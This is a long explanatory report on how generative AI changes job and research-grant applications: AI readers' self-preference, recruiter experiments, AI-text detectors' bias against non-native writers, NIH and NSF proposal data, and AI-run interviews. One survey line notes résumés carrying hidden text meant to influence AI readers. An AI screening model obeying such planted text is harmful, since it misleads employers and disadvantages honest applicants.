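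Candidates with the matching AI summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. If these figures are relative increases, as "more likely" usually means, those candidates took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places. If the figures are differences between two shares, as elsewhere in the paper, they took about 2.5 to 3.2. The effect was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and car-related jobs.

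As in the earlier example of 100 applicants for ten places, each unassisted applicant loses more as more rivals use AI. If 100 people compete for 20 interviews, 80 of them use AI, and those 80 are each 40% more likely to get an interview than the others, an unassisted applicant's chance would fall from 20% to 15%.

Choosing the wrong model seems to matter much less. Pagan and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which all the stronger candidates used one model to write their letters and all the weaker candidates used another. When everybody used the same model, about two of the 25 stronger candidates fell out of the top half. When the stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, an extra 1.8 fell out. In real applicant pools, both strong and weak candidates use a mixture of tools, so the mismatch should usually displace fewer.

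Pagan and colleagues argue that this harms poorer applicants, who may have to run a small free model on their own computer. Few people seem likely to do that. An applicant who can't spend money would normally use a free chatbot, and GPT-4o-mini, the free ChatGPT model of early 2025, wrote some of the best-liked letters in the study, though its letters scored slightly below average when the reader also had the CV.

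The paper's other conclusion about harm is that people who use no AI face a larger gap. The paper tested no human-written letters, so this conclusion relies on earlier research. The shortlisting results from Xu and colleagues support it, but they come from older models reading short summaries. It is still unclear how much 2026 models mark down a person's own letter when they can also see a full CV.

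### Two remedies for AI readers

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the bias. In the first, they told the model not to consider or guess whether a person or AI had written the résumé. In the second, they added two very small models to the main one and took a majority vote. The table shows how often the main model's own version would win in 100 pairs of equal measured quality; a fair reader would choose it in 50.

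| Main model | No remedy | Instruction | Three-model vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 81 | 65 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 90 | 65 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86 | 80 | 65 |

The vote looks like the better remedy, but random voters would achieve much of the same reduction in bias. If coin flips replaced the two small models, they would overrule the main model a quarter of the time and halve its bias. GPT-4o's version would then win about 70 times out of 100 instead of 91. The coin flips would also halve the main model's ability to pick the better résumé. Xu and colleagues chose the small models because they had little self-preference. They report how much the vote reduced bias but not how well it judged applicants, and an employer would need to check both.

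Choosing a less biased AI reader is also hard because a model's bias can change with the documents it is given. In Pagan and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the reader most affected by who wrote the letter when given letters alone, but the least affected when also given CVs. DeepSeek V3.2 became more biased when given the CV. An employer would have to test a model on the same types of documents it will read in practice, and again after each update.

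### Recruiters and ChatGPT's letters

Human readers reacted differently in *Labor market signals*, which the Journal of Labor Economics accepted in February 2026. The researchers recruited 137 students at two Dutch universities who were about to graduate and looking for work. Each had an hour to write a cover letter for a real entry-level job description from Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A random half could use ChatGPT 3.5, the free version at the time, after a ten-minute lesson in writing prompts. The others got a lesson on LinkedIn and had no access to chatbots.

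Two recruiters from each company graded the letters and CVs it received, without knowing about the experiment's two groups. The three best letters won prizes of €200 to €500, and recruiters could ask to meet strong applicants. So the students had good reasons to try hard, although they weren't formally applying for a job.

ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.22 standard deviations, which is significant only at the 10% level. It helped weak letters most, with a gain of 0.32 standard deviations at the 10th percentile. For introductions, the gain fell from 0.43 at the 10th percentile to 0.08 at the 90th. This narrows the gap between weak and strong letters, as the model by Cowgill and colleagues predicts when AI helps weaker applicants more.

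The letters also had 37% fewer errors, or about four fewer in a letter of roughly 430 words. But they used longer words and were harder to read, so recruiters saw no clear improvement in layout and clarity. By contrast, the grammar checker in the 2021 experiment made profiles more correct and easier to read.

ChatGPT improved the letters, but it had no significant effect on how likely recruiters said they were to invite applicants to an interview. The paper's explanation is that ChatGPT mainly improved introductions and closings, while interview ratings depended more on clarity and on the paragraph about why the applicant wanted the job. Most students with ChatGPT had asked for help with that paragraph, but its grades did not rise significantly.

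This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm with 137 people. The estimated improvement was 0.15 standard deviations for the motivation paragraph and 0.25 for the introduction, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The interview result is even less precise. Recruiters gave about 28% of applications written without ChatGPT a high chance of an interview. For applications written with it, the margin of error runs from roughly 14% to 48%, so the experiment can't rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

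The result is even less certain because the tool is old. Zaccaria, one of the researchers, called the findings conservative for this reason in SUFE's university newsletter article *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, and expects AI to influence hiring more as it improves. A 2026 model that can question applicants about their reasons for applying might well improve the motivation paragraph. The effect on interviews would depend on whether recruiters still believed such paragraphs once everyone had a good one.

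### When recruiters know who used AI

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters from Britain and other European countries each graded five letters from a set of twelve. Students had written six of the letters with ChatGPT and six without, and the two kinds had similar average grades. One group of recruiters did not know that AI had been used, a second knew that some letters had been written with AI but not which ones, and a third knew which ones.

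Recruiters in the third group did not mark down assisted letters. Their odds of giving an assisted letter a high interview rating were almost the same as those of recruiters who knew nothing about AI use. For unassisted letters, their odds were about 30% higher, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level. Because interviews are limited, higher ratings for unassisted applicants can still hurt those who admit to using AI.

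The paper emphasizes the bonus for strong letters. The table shows the results for letters from the top third of the first experiment, again compared with those from recruiters who knew nothing.

| Top-third letters | Recruiters knew some had help | Recruiters knew which had help |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, overall grade (standard deviations) | −0.16 | +0.09 |
| Assisted, overall grade (standard deviations) | +0.04 | +0.13 |
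| Unassisted, odds of a high interview rating | −43% | +30% |
| Assisted, odds of a high interview rating | −2% | +20% |

For unassisted letters, the gap between the two columns is statistically significant (p = 0.01 for interview ratings), but more of it comes from the first column than from the second. Strong letters seem to have lost value when recruiters suspected that any of them might be AI-written, and to have regained it when recruiters knew they were not. The improvement over knowing nothing could be due to chance.

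The result therefore seems to reflect readers penalizing suspected AI use at least as much as rewarding writing done without AI. This fits with how unassisted letters were discounted on Freelancer.com, and with the earlier model in which the best unassisted writers lose most.

Only four letters were in the top third, two of each kind, so the result may depend on something peculiar to them. The recruiters also earned a fixed fee and weren't filling a real job.

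About half of the recruiters favoured making applicants disclose AI use, and Zaccaria notes that the European Union is discussing transparency rules of this kind. These results suggest that disclosure would benefit people who write without AI if everyone told the truth. But if nobody can check, applicants who use AI and deny it get the same advantage as those who wrote alone, and only those who admit using it lose.

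### Can readers recognize AI writing?

The recruiters who knew that some letters had AI help tried to identify them. They were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. More confident recruiters were no more accurate, and younger recruiters were more confident but not measurably more accurate.

The test was hard because the students had mixed ChatGPT's text with their own and each recruiter saw only five letters. A client who receives dozens of proposals for one job has a better chance of spotting AI-written text, because they can notice several applicants using the same phrases, as some clients on Freelancer.com probably did. Recruiters may also have improved since spring 2024, but applicants now have better tools too.

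In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven AI-text detectors on essays people had written for an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but few of those by American schoolchildren. Many detectors used predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the non-native writers' essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

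Those error rates describe detectors from early 2023 and don't show how well a current product works. An employer should still ask a vendor how often its detector wrongly flags non-native writers, because a low average error rate can hide a high one for a minority of applicants. If such a detector screens applications, a non-native speaker who writes alone may do worse than one who lets AI rewrite everything.

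### Real applicants rejected as fakes

In a Greenhouse survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, 90% thought they had turned away real candidates because they suspected applications were fake or AI-generated, and 34% said they did so often, according to *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (Human Resources Director, 2026). Among 500 respondents in Britain and Ireland, 89% thought they had turned away real candidates for this reason, according to *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026).

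These figures measure what employers believe, not how often they were wrong. An employer rarely finds out whether a rejected applicant was real, and the 90% could include someone who thinks it happened once in a thousand applications. Greenhouse sells hiring software and recommends AI-run interviews as a solution, so it benefits if employers worry about their current screening.

Employers do have reasons to be suspicious. In Britain and Ireland, 55% of those surveyed had seen applicants claim skills they didn't have, and 25% had seen résumés with hidden text meant to influence AI readers. But the survey's phrase "fake or AI-generated" lumps together people who don't exist or are lying about who they are and real people who had help with their writing.

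Even a perfect AI detector would be a bad way to find fake applications. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applications are fake and all of those are AI-written, while 60% of the 950 real applicants also used AI. The detector would flag 620 applications, and 570 of them (92%) would come from real people. A recruiter who rejected half the applications at random would turn away 475 real applicants and let 25 fakes through.

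Most of those real applicants would have been turned down anyway, since Greenhouse says only about three in 100 applications reach an interview. The harm falls mainly on the few who would otherwise have been chosen, and another applicant takes their place. The employer loses only if the replacement is worse. But an applicant whose own careful letter looked too good can't know why it failed, and may reasonably decide to use AI next time.

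## Research grants

Most of the evidence so far comes from jobs and freelance contracts, but research grants differ in ways that affect who gains from AI. A funder usually has a fixed budget, so each award leaves less money for other applicants, and applicants rarely compete by offering to work for less.

The text also matters more in a grant application than in a freelance one. A grant proposal can run to many pages and sets out the work itself, so reviewers judge the idea along with the person, whereas a client who wants a website already knows what the job is and uses the proposal to choose who does it. If a chatbot points out that a planned experiment lacks a control group, the applicant may submit a better project as well as a better document. Neither the signalling view nor the clarity view covers that benefit.

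Reviewers are usually experts in the field, which should make them harder to impress with fluent prose, but they often disagree. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study of 4,000 social science proposals in which the correlation between reviewers' scores was only 0.2. If each score is the proposal's merit plus the reviewer's own random error, merit accounts for 20% of the variation in a single score and about 43% of the variation in an average of three.

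With so much noise, small differences in presentation could decide which of many good proposals win. In the 2025 call for the European Union's postdoctoral fellowships, 9,847 applicants scored at least 85% but got no money, according to Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions' *MSCA Seal of Excellence awarded to 9,847 outstanding postdoctoral researchers* (2026). That is about six such applicants for each of the 1,610 winners.

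A few funders also use AI to help read applications. La Caixa uses language models to pick out proposals that are unlikely to succeed, with a quick human check. CRANE, which ran a call for cybersecurity research, agreed to reassess every application after a backlash against its use of AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026).

### The NIH and NSF study

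The most detailed evidence on AI and grant success comes from two American funders, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most of the country's biomedical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which covers science more broadly. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) draws on all the proposals with start dates from 2021 to 2025 that researchers at two large universities sent to these agencies, about 4,100 to NIH and 1,600 to NSF. These include rejected proposals, which usually stay confidential. The paper also uses the public abstracts of about 74,000 NIH awards and 57,000 NSF awards.

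To estimate AI use, researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and compared the two versions to find words the model uses more often than people do. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 1.4% of sentences in 2024, AI probably wrote or altered about 10% of that year's sentences, because 90% of 1% plus 10% of 5% is 1.4%. The real method combines many words.

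Estimated AI use rose sharply from 2023 at both agencies. Abstracts since then form two clusters, one near zero and one at around 10–15% of sentences, or about two sentences in an abstract of 15. An estimate based on so little text is rough, and the rest of the proposal may contain much more AI writing or much less.

Qian and colleagues then fitted regressions of the form

outcome = *β* × AI use + year + field + investigator + amount of money + chance

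The investigator term restricts the comparison to proposals by the same researcher, so AI can't look helpful just because stronger scientists use it more. The table compares projects at the 75th percentile of AI use with those at the 25th.

| | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of funding | +4 percentage points | No significant difference |
| Distinctiveness of funded projects (percentile) | −4 | −5 |
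| Publications in the first year or two | +5% | No significant difference |

If 20% of a researcher's NIH proposals with little AI use won funding, the first row implies that about 24% of those with high AI use did. That is a big difference for a couple of sentences in an abstract to make, though they may indicate heavier AI use elsewhere in the proposal. The extra NIH publications were mostly ordinary papers, and AI use was not significantly associated with the number of papers among the 5% most cited in their field.

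The results on proposal success don't establish that the two agencies differ, because the NSF sample is less than half the size of the NIH one and may have been too small to detect a similar advantage. The publication results draw on far more awards, but papers are a worse measure of output at NSF, which also funds software, datasets and training.

### Could something else explain the NIH result?

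Comparing proposals by the same researcher removes lasting differences between people, but not differences between the proposals. Suppose a cancer researcher uses ChatGPT to adapt old text for a proposal that extends a project NIH already funds. The researcher then writes a second proposal, to test a new theory, without AI. The first is more likely to be funded however it is written, so AI use would predict success without contributing to it. Qian and colleagues raise this possibility and describe all their results as correlations.

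The timing of AI use could distort the results in a similar way. A researcher might use AI more when revising a rejected proposal, which the reviewers' comments have already improved. Or a young scientist might start using ChatGPT in the same year they get their first strong results. The year term wouldn't correct for either case, because it removes only the trends that all researchers share.

Another, simpler explanation for the publication result is that people who draft proposals with AI probably draft papers with it too, so they may publish sooner even if the funded research is no better.

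*LLM-assisted proposal writing in competitive R&D funding* (2026) covers every application by a firm to Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, from 2021 to 2024. The researchers compared repeated submissions of the same proposal and found no sign that adopting AI lowered scores. Proposals that relied heavily on AI-generated text did get lower scores and were less likely to win, but less innovative firms used AI more, which probably explains much of the gap. At NIH, comparing proposals with and without heavy AI use could be misleading in the other direction, because researchers may use AI more on their safer projects.

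A funder could settle the question by offering a writing tool to a random half of the applicants in a real grant call. Neither study had data from such an experiment.

### Are AI-assisted projects less original?

Qian and colleagues measured distinctiveness by converting each abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They calculated the average distance between that list and those of all the projects the same agency had funded the year before, then ranked the projects within each year. A five-point fall would move a project from the 50th percentile to the 45th. AI use was associated with lower distinctiveness at both agencies, among submitted proposals as well as funded ones.

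AI-style wording doesn't seem to explain why AI-assisted proposals are less distinctive. When the researchers had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, the new versions were about as distinctive as the originals. So either AI steers people towards familiar ideas, or people use AI more when their ideas are already familiar. Because the test used finished abstracts, it doesn't show what happens when somebody asks a chatbot to suggest a project's aims. The researchers also found that AI-assisted proposals were no further than others from the investigator's own earlier proposals, so people weren't using AI to move into new areas.

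The paper's evidence shows that AI-assisted projects are closer to recent awards than the same researchers' other projects are. The paper concludes that the portfolio is shifting towards the centre of recently funded work, but its main measure can't show that. The measure ranks projects within each year, so its average stays at about 50 however alike the projects become. Finding out whether American science as a whole has narrowed would require a comparison across years.

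### More applications for the same money

Applications to some European schemes have risen sharply. The European Research Council (ERC) gives early-career scientists Starting Grants of about €1.5 million over five years. The ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025) reports a 22.4% increase for the 2026 call, after 13% the year before. The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) reports a 60.4% increase for the 2027 call, which closed in October 2026.

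Applications for Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships rose by a similar amount a year earlier, 64.6% according to NKS MSC's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowship Call 2025*. Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions reported another record in September 2026.

| Scheme | Call | Applications | Grants | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC Starting Grants | 2025 | about 3,930 | – | 12.2% |
| | 2026 | 4,807 | 421 | 8.8% |
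| | 2027 | 7,710 | up to 373 | 4.8% (projected) |
| Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships | 2024 | 10,360 | – | – |
| | 2025 | 17,066 | 1,610 | 9.6% |
| | 2026 | 21,627 | about 1,740 | 8% (projected) |

The past ERC success rates come from EU-Büro's *Results of the ERC Starting Grant Call 2026*. The last row scales up the original estimate of 1,600 fellowships because the Commission has since raised the budget from €399 million to €434 million (The Brussels Times, *700 researchers get €210m in extra EU funding*, 2026).

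The latest drop in the ERC success rate comes mostly from the increase in applications. The cut in grants alone would have lowered the rate from 8.8% to 7.8%, while the extra applications alone would have lowered it to 5.5%. But the ERC had also extended eligibility from researchers who earned their doctorate two to seven years ago to anyone who earned it up to ten years ago. That doubles the window from five years to ten, which could produce a 60% rise in applications even if nobody had changed how they write.

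ERC president Maria Leptin said that language models help people write proposals much faster, but the ERC can't tell how much of the new applications was written by AI, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026). The same article mentions cuts to national research budgets and American scientists looking for money abroad.

Application numbers for the ERC's other grants give reason to doubt that AI is the main cause. Applicants had better AI tools in 2026 than in 2025, but applications for mid-career Consolidator Grants fell slightly in 2026. Applications for Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, rose by only 3.9% that year, after rising by about 31% in 2025, the ERC reported.

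Other funders and officials disagree about why applications have risen. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, credited the record number of fellowship applications to Europe's appeal to researchers. Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* pointed to cuts in American science funding and a crackdown on immigration there. According to SwissCore's *Impact of the use of LLMs in proposal writing*, the president of the European Innovation Council, which funds new technology, thought AI could partly explain the increase in applications to the council. Applications to one of its schemes rose from 257 in 2023 to 611 in 2025. Denmark's science minister told Science|Business that "possibly AI-generated applications" were overwhelming the country's public research foundations.

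UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, said in September 2026 that generative AI was changing how people develop applications and that demand was still growing. It said application volumes were very high for some calls, but gave no figures and did not say how much of the demand was due to AI. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, adds that tighter funding puts researchers and universities under more pressure to win the grants that remain.

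NIH's success rate depends on how it pays for grants as well as on how many applications it receives. Berg (2026) discusses NIH's move towards paying for several years of a grant at the start in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*. A four-year grant of $250,000 a year would normally take $250,000 from this year's budget. If NIH pays for all four years at once, the grant takes $1 million, so NIH can start only a quarter as many new grants with the same money. Success rates can therefore fall sharply even if the number of applications stays the same.

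Whatever the cause, the extra competition can cancel out the time that AI saves. If an ERC application takes 30 working days, applicants spent about 340 days per grant awarded in the 2026 call and about 620 in the 2027 call. AI would have to cut the work to under 17 days per application to return the total per grant to its 2026 level.

### NIH's cap and its rule on AI

NIH introduced two restrictions after noticing that some investigators were submitting large numbers of applications. One, described in NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), limits each principal investigator (the researcher who leads a project) to six applications per calendar year, for deadlines from September 25, 2025 onward. The limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, including those with several leaders, but not training or conference grants.

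NIH assigns applications to years by review round rather than submission date. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) tells its researchers in *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* that the 2027 allowance covers deadlines from May 25, 2026 to May 7, 2027. NIH doesn't seem to have revised either restriction in 2026, and UCSF describes the original notice as still in effect.

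NIH's cap on applications affects only about 1.3% of applicants, according to Ground News' *NIH Warns Researchers to Avoid AI in Grant Applications*, a summary of press reports. If so, it does little for everybody else. Suppose 13 of every 1,000 applicants would send 12 applications each and the rest send two. Limiting those 13 to six each cuts the total from 2,130 to 2,052, which raises a 10% success rate to 10.4%. The 13 lose about half the grants they could have expected.

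Under the second restriction, NIH will not consider applications that are "substantially developed by AI", or contain sections that are, because it does not regard them as the applicant's original ideas. The rule still allows some AI help. A researcher who has a chatbot draft the research plan has probably broken it, but one who only asks for a few sentences to be tidied probably has not. Even that light editing would be enough to put an abstract in the high-use cluster in the study by Qian and colleagues. Applicants have to judge the cases in between for themselves, and UCSF requires its investigators to certify that they have complied.

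Penalties for breaking the rule include withholding future awards and ending the grant, according to CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. CITI Program also says that NIH uses AI-detection technology. As the previous section described, detectors from early 2023 wrongly flagged many essays by non-native English writers as AI-written. If NIH's tools make similar mistakes, the rule will be riskiest for honest applicants who write in a second language.

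Detection also gets harder as models change. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted words typical of AI in 221,425 funded abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UKRI. By 2026 it had fallen well below its peak at NSF and UKRI but was still rising at NIH. The declines may mean that researchers are using AI less, that newer models produce fewer of these words, or that applicants have learned to delete them. The continued rise at NIH doesn't show that its rule has failed, since awards appear months after researchers apply.

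### Which researchers benefit?

People writing in a second language seem to be adopting AI quickly. By the end of 2024, about 40% of the abstracts in firms' Horizon Europe applications contained AI-modified text. Use was more common among younger firms and among firms in countries with weaker English and less economic development. In American surveys, by contrast, people with more money and education use chatbots more. A large company can pay a consultant to write its application, so a free chatbot helps it less.

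These firms use AI more, but the comparison of repeated submissions gives no clear evidence that AI changed reviewers' decisions in either direction. Their main gain may be that they can apply at all. To find out whether that brings them more grants, researchers would need to track their share of awards as AI spread. Results for firms are also a poor guide to universities, where writing is part of applicants' jobs.

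There is even less evidence about universities and colleges without a grant office. AI can do some of a grant office's work, such as editing text and checking it against the rules of a call, but it can't replace a well-equipped laboratory or colleagues who have sat on review panels. The NIH and NSF study doesn't show whether these institutions gain or lose, because both of its universities were large research institutions.

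Researchers who submit many proposals should gain most where applications are unlimited, since AI saves them time on each one. NIH's cap on applications removes much of that advantage. According to the University of South Bohemia's *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme*, the ERC normally allows only one proposal per applicant. Its applicants can therefore use the saved time only to improve that proposal or to apply elsewhere.

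Researchers with conventional ideas probably benefit more than those with unusual ones, though the evidence is only correlational. Language models are trained on many descriptions of standard projects, and reviewers already tend to favour work that is ready to start. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two imaginary studies of AI-driven news systems. One concerns a widely used English-language system and already has data and early results. The other concerns a language with few speakers, and the team might spend the first year building a dataset. A panel could reasonably call the first more feasible, but if panels always do so, nobody will build the dataset. AI can improve the second team's prose without supplying the early results they lack.

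Overloaded panels could make this worse. Some ERC panels now must assess more than 250 proposals, up from between 50 and 150, and the ERC no longer requires them to discuss every one in depth. Reviewers with less time per proposal may rely more on the applicant's track record, as clients on Freelancer.com did when letters became less informative. Unknown researchers with unusual projects could lose the most, because their proposals especially need a careful reading.

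## Other ways of choosing and who bears their cost

Clients on Freelancer.com responded to AI-written letters by relying more on reputation. Employers and funders can also use referrals, tests or interviews, or limit how many people apply. Each method requires something different from applicants, so each puts different people at a disadvantage.

| Method | What it can reveal | What applicants give up | Who can least afford it |
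|---|---|---|---|
| Track record or referral | Past work, or that somebody will vouch for them | Earlier work and time spent building contacts | Newcomers |
| Test or work sample | Skill at the task | Unpaid hours | People with little spare time |
| Interview | How well they answer questions | Time, and sometimes travel | People who live far away or speak the language less well |
| Application fee | That they expect to gain more than the fee | Money | Poor applicants |
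| Limited tokens | Which employers they prefer | The chance to use the token elsewhere | People without good advice |
| Cap on applications | A little about which jobs they prefer | Extra attempts | People with a small chance at each job |
| Lottery | Nothing | Any advantage from being better | The strongest applicants |

### Track records and recommendations

Newcomers cannot build a track record until somebody hires them. A client who hires a newcomer takes a risk, but the public review afterwards also helps every other client, so clients have too little reason to try new people.

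For *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), Amanda Pallais randomly chose 952 of 3,767 applicants on the freelance marketplace oDesk and hired them for about ten hours of data entry each. She gave them either a brief or a more detailed public evaluation. Over the next two months, these workers found more work and earned more than the other applicants. Earnings nearly tripled among those with no previous experience on the site, though from a low base. More detailed evaluations also helped workers on average. Under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market exceeded the cost of hiring the workers.

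A marketplace could pay for first jobs in the same way. It would probably need a different task, since AI can now do much routine data entry.

A recommendation can also help somebody with a short record. The economist Judd Kessler, writing for Knowledge at Wharton, describes an experiment he ran with Sara Heller, in which randomly chosen young people received a recommendation letter from their summer job supervisor. Receiving the letter raised their employment by 4.5% over the next year and their earnings by 4.9% over four years. Kessler and Heller estimate that including it in an application raised both by 10–15%. It doesn't matter if the supervisor uses AI to write the letter, because its value comes from the supervisor's willingness to stand by it.

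Kessler also suggests that applicants show interest by meeting employees for coffee or volunteering to interview in person. These are costly signals, and they are harder to afford for applicants who live far away or have little money. American medical students applying for residencies (jobs as trainee specialists) spent a median of $3,000 on travel to interviews, according to a survey that Nwogu, Feng and colleagues (2026) cite in *The Society of Academic Urology*. A poor applicant who turns down such a trip may be just as interested in the job as a rich one who goes.

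### Falling back on group averages

Readers who know little about an individual may judge them by what they believe about the person's group, which economists call statistical discrimination. In a simple version, the reader's estimate of an applicant's ability is

*ρ*² × individual score + (1 − *ρ*²) × group average

where *ρ*² is the measure of informativeness used earlier. Suppose a reader believes that group A averages 60 and group B averages 50, and an applicant from each group sends a letter that scores 70. If *ρ*² is 0.50, the reader rates them 65 and 60. If AI lowers *ρ*² to 0.21, the ratings become about 62 and 54. The letters are equally good in both cases, but the gap between the two applicants grows from 5 points to about 8.

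The best-known experiment on this concerns criminal records. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, partly to help Black men, who are more likely to have a record. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers in New York City and New Jersey before and after such laws took effect. They randomly varied whether the applicant had a record and whether his name suggested he was Black or white.

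Employers who asked about criminal records called back 13.4% of applicants without one and 8.2% of those with one, according to J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*. Ban-the-box laws removed that question from job applications, so Black men without a record could no longer say so there. White applicants got 7% more callbacks than Black applicants before the laws and 45% more afterwards, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Economics: Study Finds Employer Bias Increased After 'Ban-the-Box'*.

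But the employers did not use the best evidence they had left. Some of the fictitious men had a GED, a certificate for people who didn't finish high school, and some had a gap in their employment. Neither made a difference to callbacks, although a GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does. Employers may have been mistaken about which groups have records, or they may have been prejudiced to begin with.

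Later research on these laws is mixed. The Washington Examiner's *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination* describes two studies. Jennifer Doleac found that Black and Hispanic men without degrees became less likely to have a job. Shoag and Veuger found that the laws helped low-skilled Black workers and probably harmed women.

The comparison with AI-written letters holds in one important way, since in both cases a good applicant loses an easy way to stand out from the group. Freelance clients can see a worker's country, and on the marketplace in the 2021 résumé experiment, workers in the United States had higher average ratings than those elsewhere. A client who stops trusting letters could start avoiding workers outside the United States, including excellent ones.

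In other ways the comparison is weak. The laws removed a definite fact, the applicant's criminal record, from the form, whereas a letter was always a rough guide and still contains facts that readers can check. An employer who distrusts letters can also add a test or an interview straight away. And letters already put some groups at a disadvantage. If employers used to mark down non-native speakers for clumsy English, those applicants may gain when writing counts for less, even if employers also start to rely more on stereotypes. Agan and Starr's results therefore give employers good reason to check their callbacks by group, but the size of any change is hard to predict from them.

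### Tests and work samples

A test can show whether applicants have the skills they claim. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied 30–40 minute AI-run interviews for junior technical jobs, which included a short coding task. About 21% of applicants who completed the interview for a web developer job had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An expert who reviewed 60 recordings agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments about whether a candidate had shown a skill.

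Some people worry that tests put minority applicants at a disadvantage. Aka and colleagues cite earlier work by Autor and Scarborough that found no evidence of this for standardized assessments, but other studies have had mixed results.

The clearest burden on applicants is time. In one of the experiments by Aka and colleagues, 1,108 people completed the AI interview for four advertised jobs. At 35 minutes each, that is about 650 hours of unpaid work. Testing a thousand people takes an employer hardly any more effort than testing ten, so employers have little reason to limit the number. Parents of small children and people with two jobs may find it hardest to make time.

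Tests also make little sense for small jobs. An application for a typical coding job on Freelancer.com was worth at most about $1.70 to the sender in 2024. An applicant who spent 35 minutes on a test would earn less than $3 an hour at that rate, and skilled people would probably be the first to refuse. The employer could test only a shortlist, but would then need another way to choose it.

### Interviews run by AI

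*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes the largest experiment on AI interviewers. The recruitment company PSG Global Solutions was hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, and the researchers randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Both the human and AI interviewers followed the same guide and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants also took a language and reasoning test, and human recruiters made every hiring decision.

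Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Most of the company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse or no better, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*.

The retention figure helps show whether the extra hires were any good, which the 2021 résumé experiment left open. If AI interviews had only added 12 offers to every 100, those 12 would have had to produce as many lasting hires as 17 ordinary offers. More likely, the interviews also helped recruiters choose better among the other applicants. One month is a short time, but Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revision of the paper, add that the people hired were no less productive.

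The transcripts suggest this happened because the AI covered more of the required topics and drew out more of the kinds of answers that predicted offers in human interviews. Recruiters gave fewer low scores and more middling ones after AI interviews, while the share of high scores stayed the same. So the AI may have mainly helped adequate applicants who would have seemed weaker with a hurried interviewer.

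Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, although the AI seemed less natural. Reports of gender discrimination fell from 6.0% to 3.3%. But 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. The company supplied the data but played no part in the analysis, and Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to it after the study.

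The experiment compares two kinds of interview, so it doesn't show what happens when an employer replaces letters with interviews. Aka and colleagues come closer to testing this. They randomly decided whether recruiters would see a report on each candidate's AI interview or only the résumé and a computer-generated résumé score. In final interviews, hiring managers who didn't know which recruiters had seen the reports passed 46% of the candidates shortlisted with the reports and 29% of those shortlisted without them, a difference of 17.5 percentage points (standard error 8.5). Two of the researchers work for micro1, the company that makes the AI interviewer, and passing a final interview doesn't show that a candidate will do the job well.

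The reports helped most with junior candidates. Aka and colleagues used older data to model who would pass the final interview. Adding the AI interview increased how often their model ranked a successful junior candidate above an unsuccessful one from 62% to 79%. For more senior candidates, the figure rose only from 78% to 86%. AI interviews could therefore help newcomers, who lose out when employers rely more on reputation.

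An interview can help only those who take part. About 75% of the people micro1 invited didn't complete the interview. Five months later, 16% of those who hadn't completed it reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who completed it and failed. This suggests that completing the interview partly showed how seriously a person was looking for work, as writing a careful letter once did.

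One-way interviews, in which applicants record answers without talking to anyone, seem to deter strong applicants. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 3,300 applicants for American technology jobs to different kinds of interview or to none. About 85% continued when there was no interview, 68% with a live online interview and 40% with a one-way recording. The recordings deterred many of the most qualified applicants, and women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete them.

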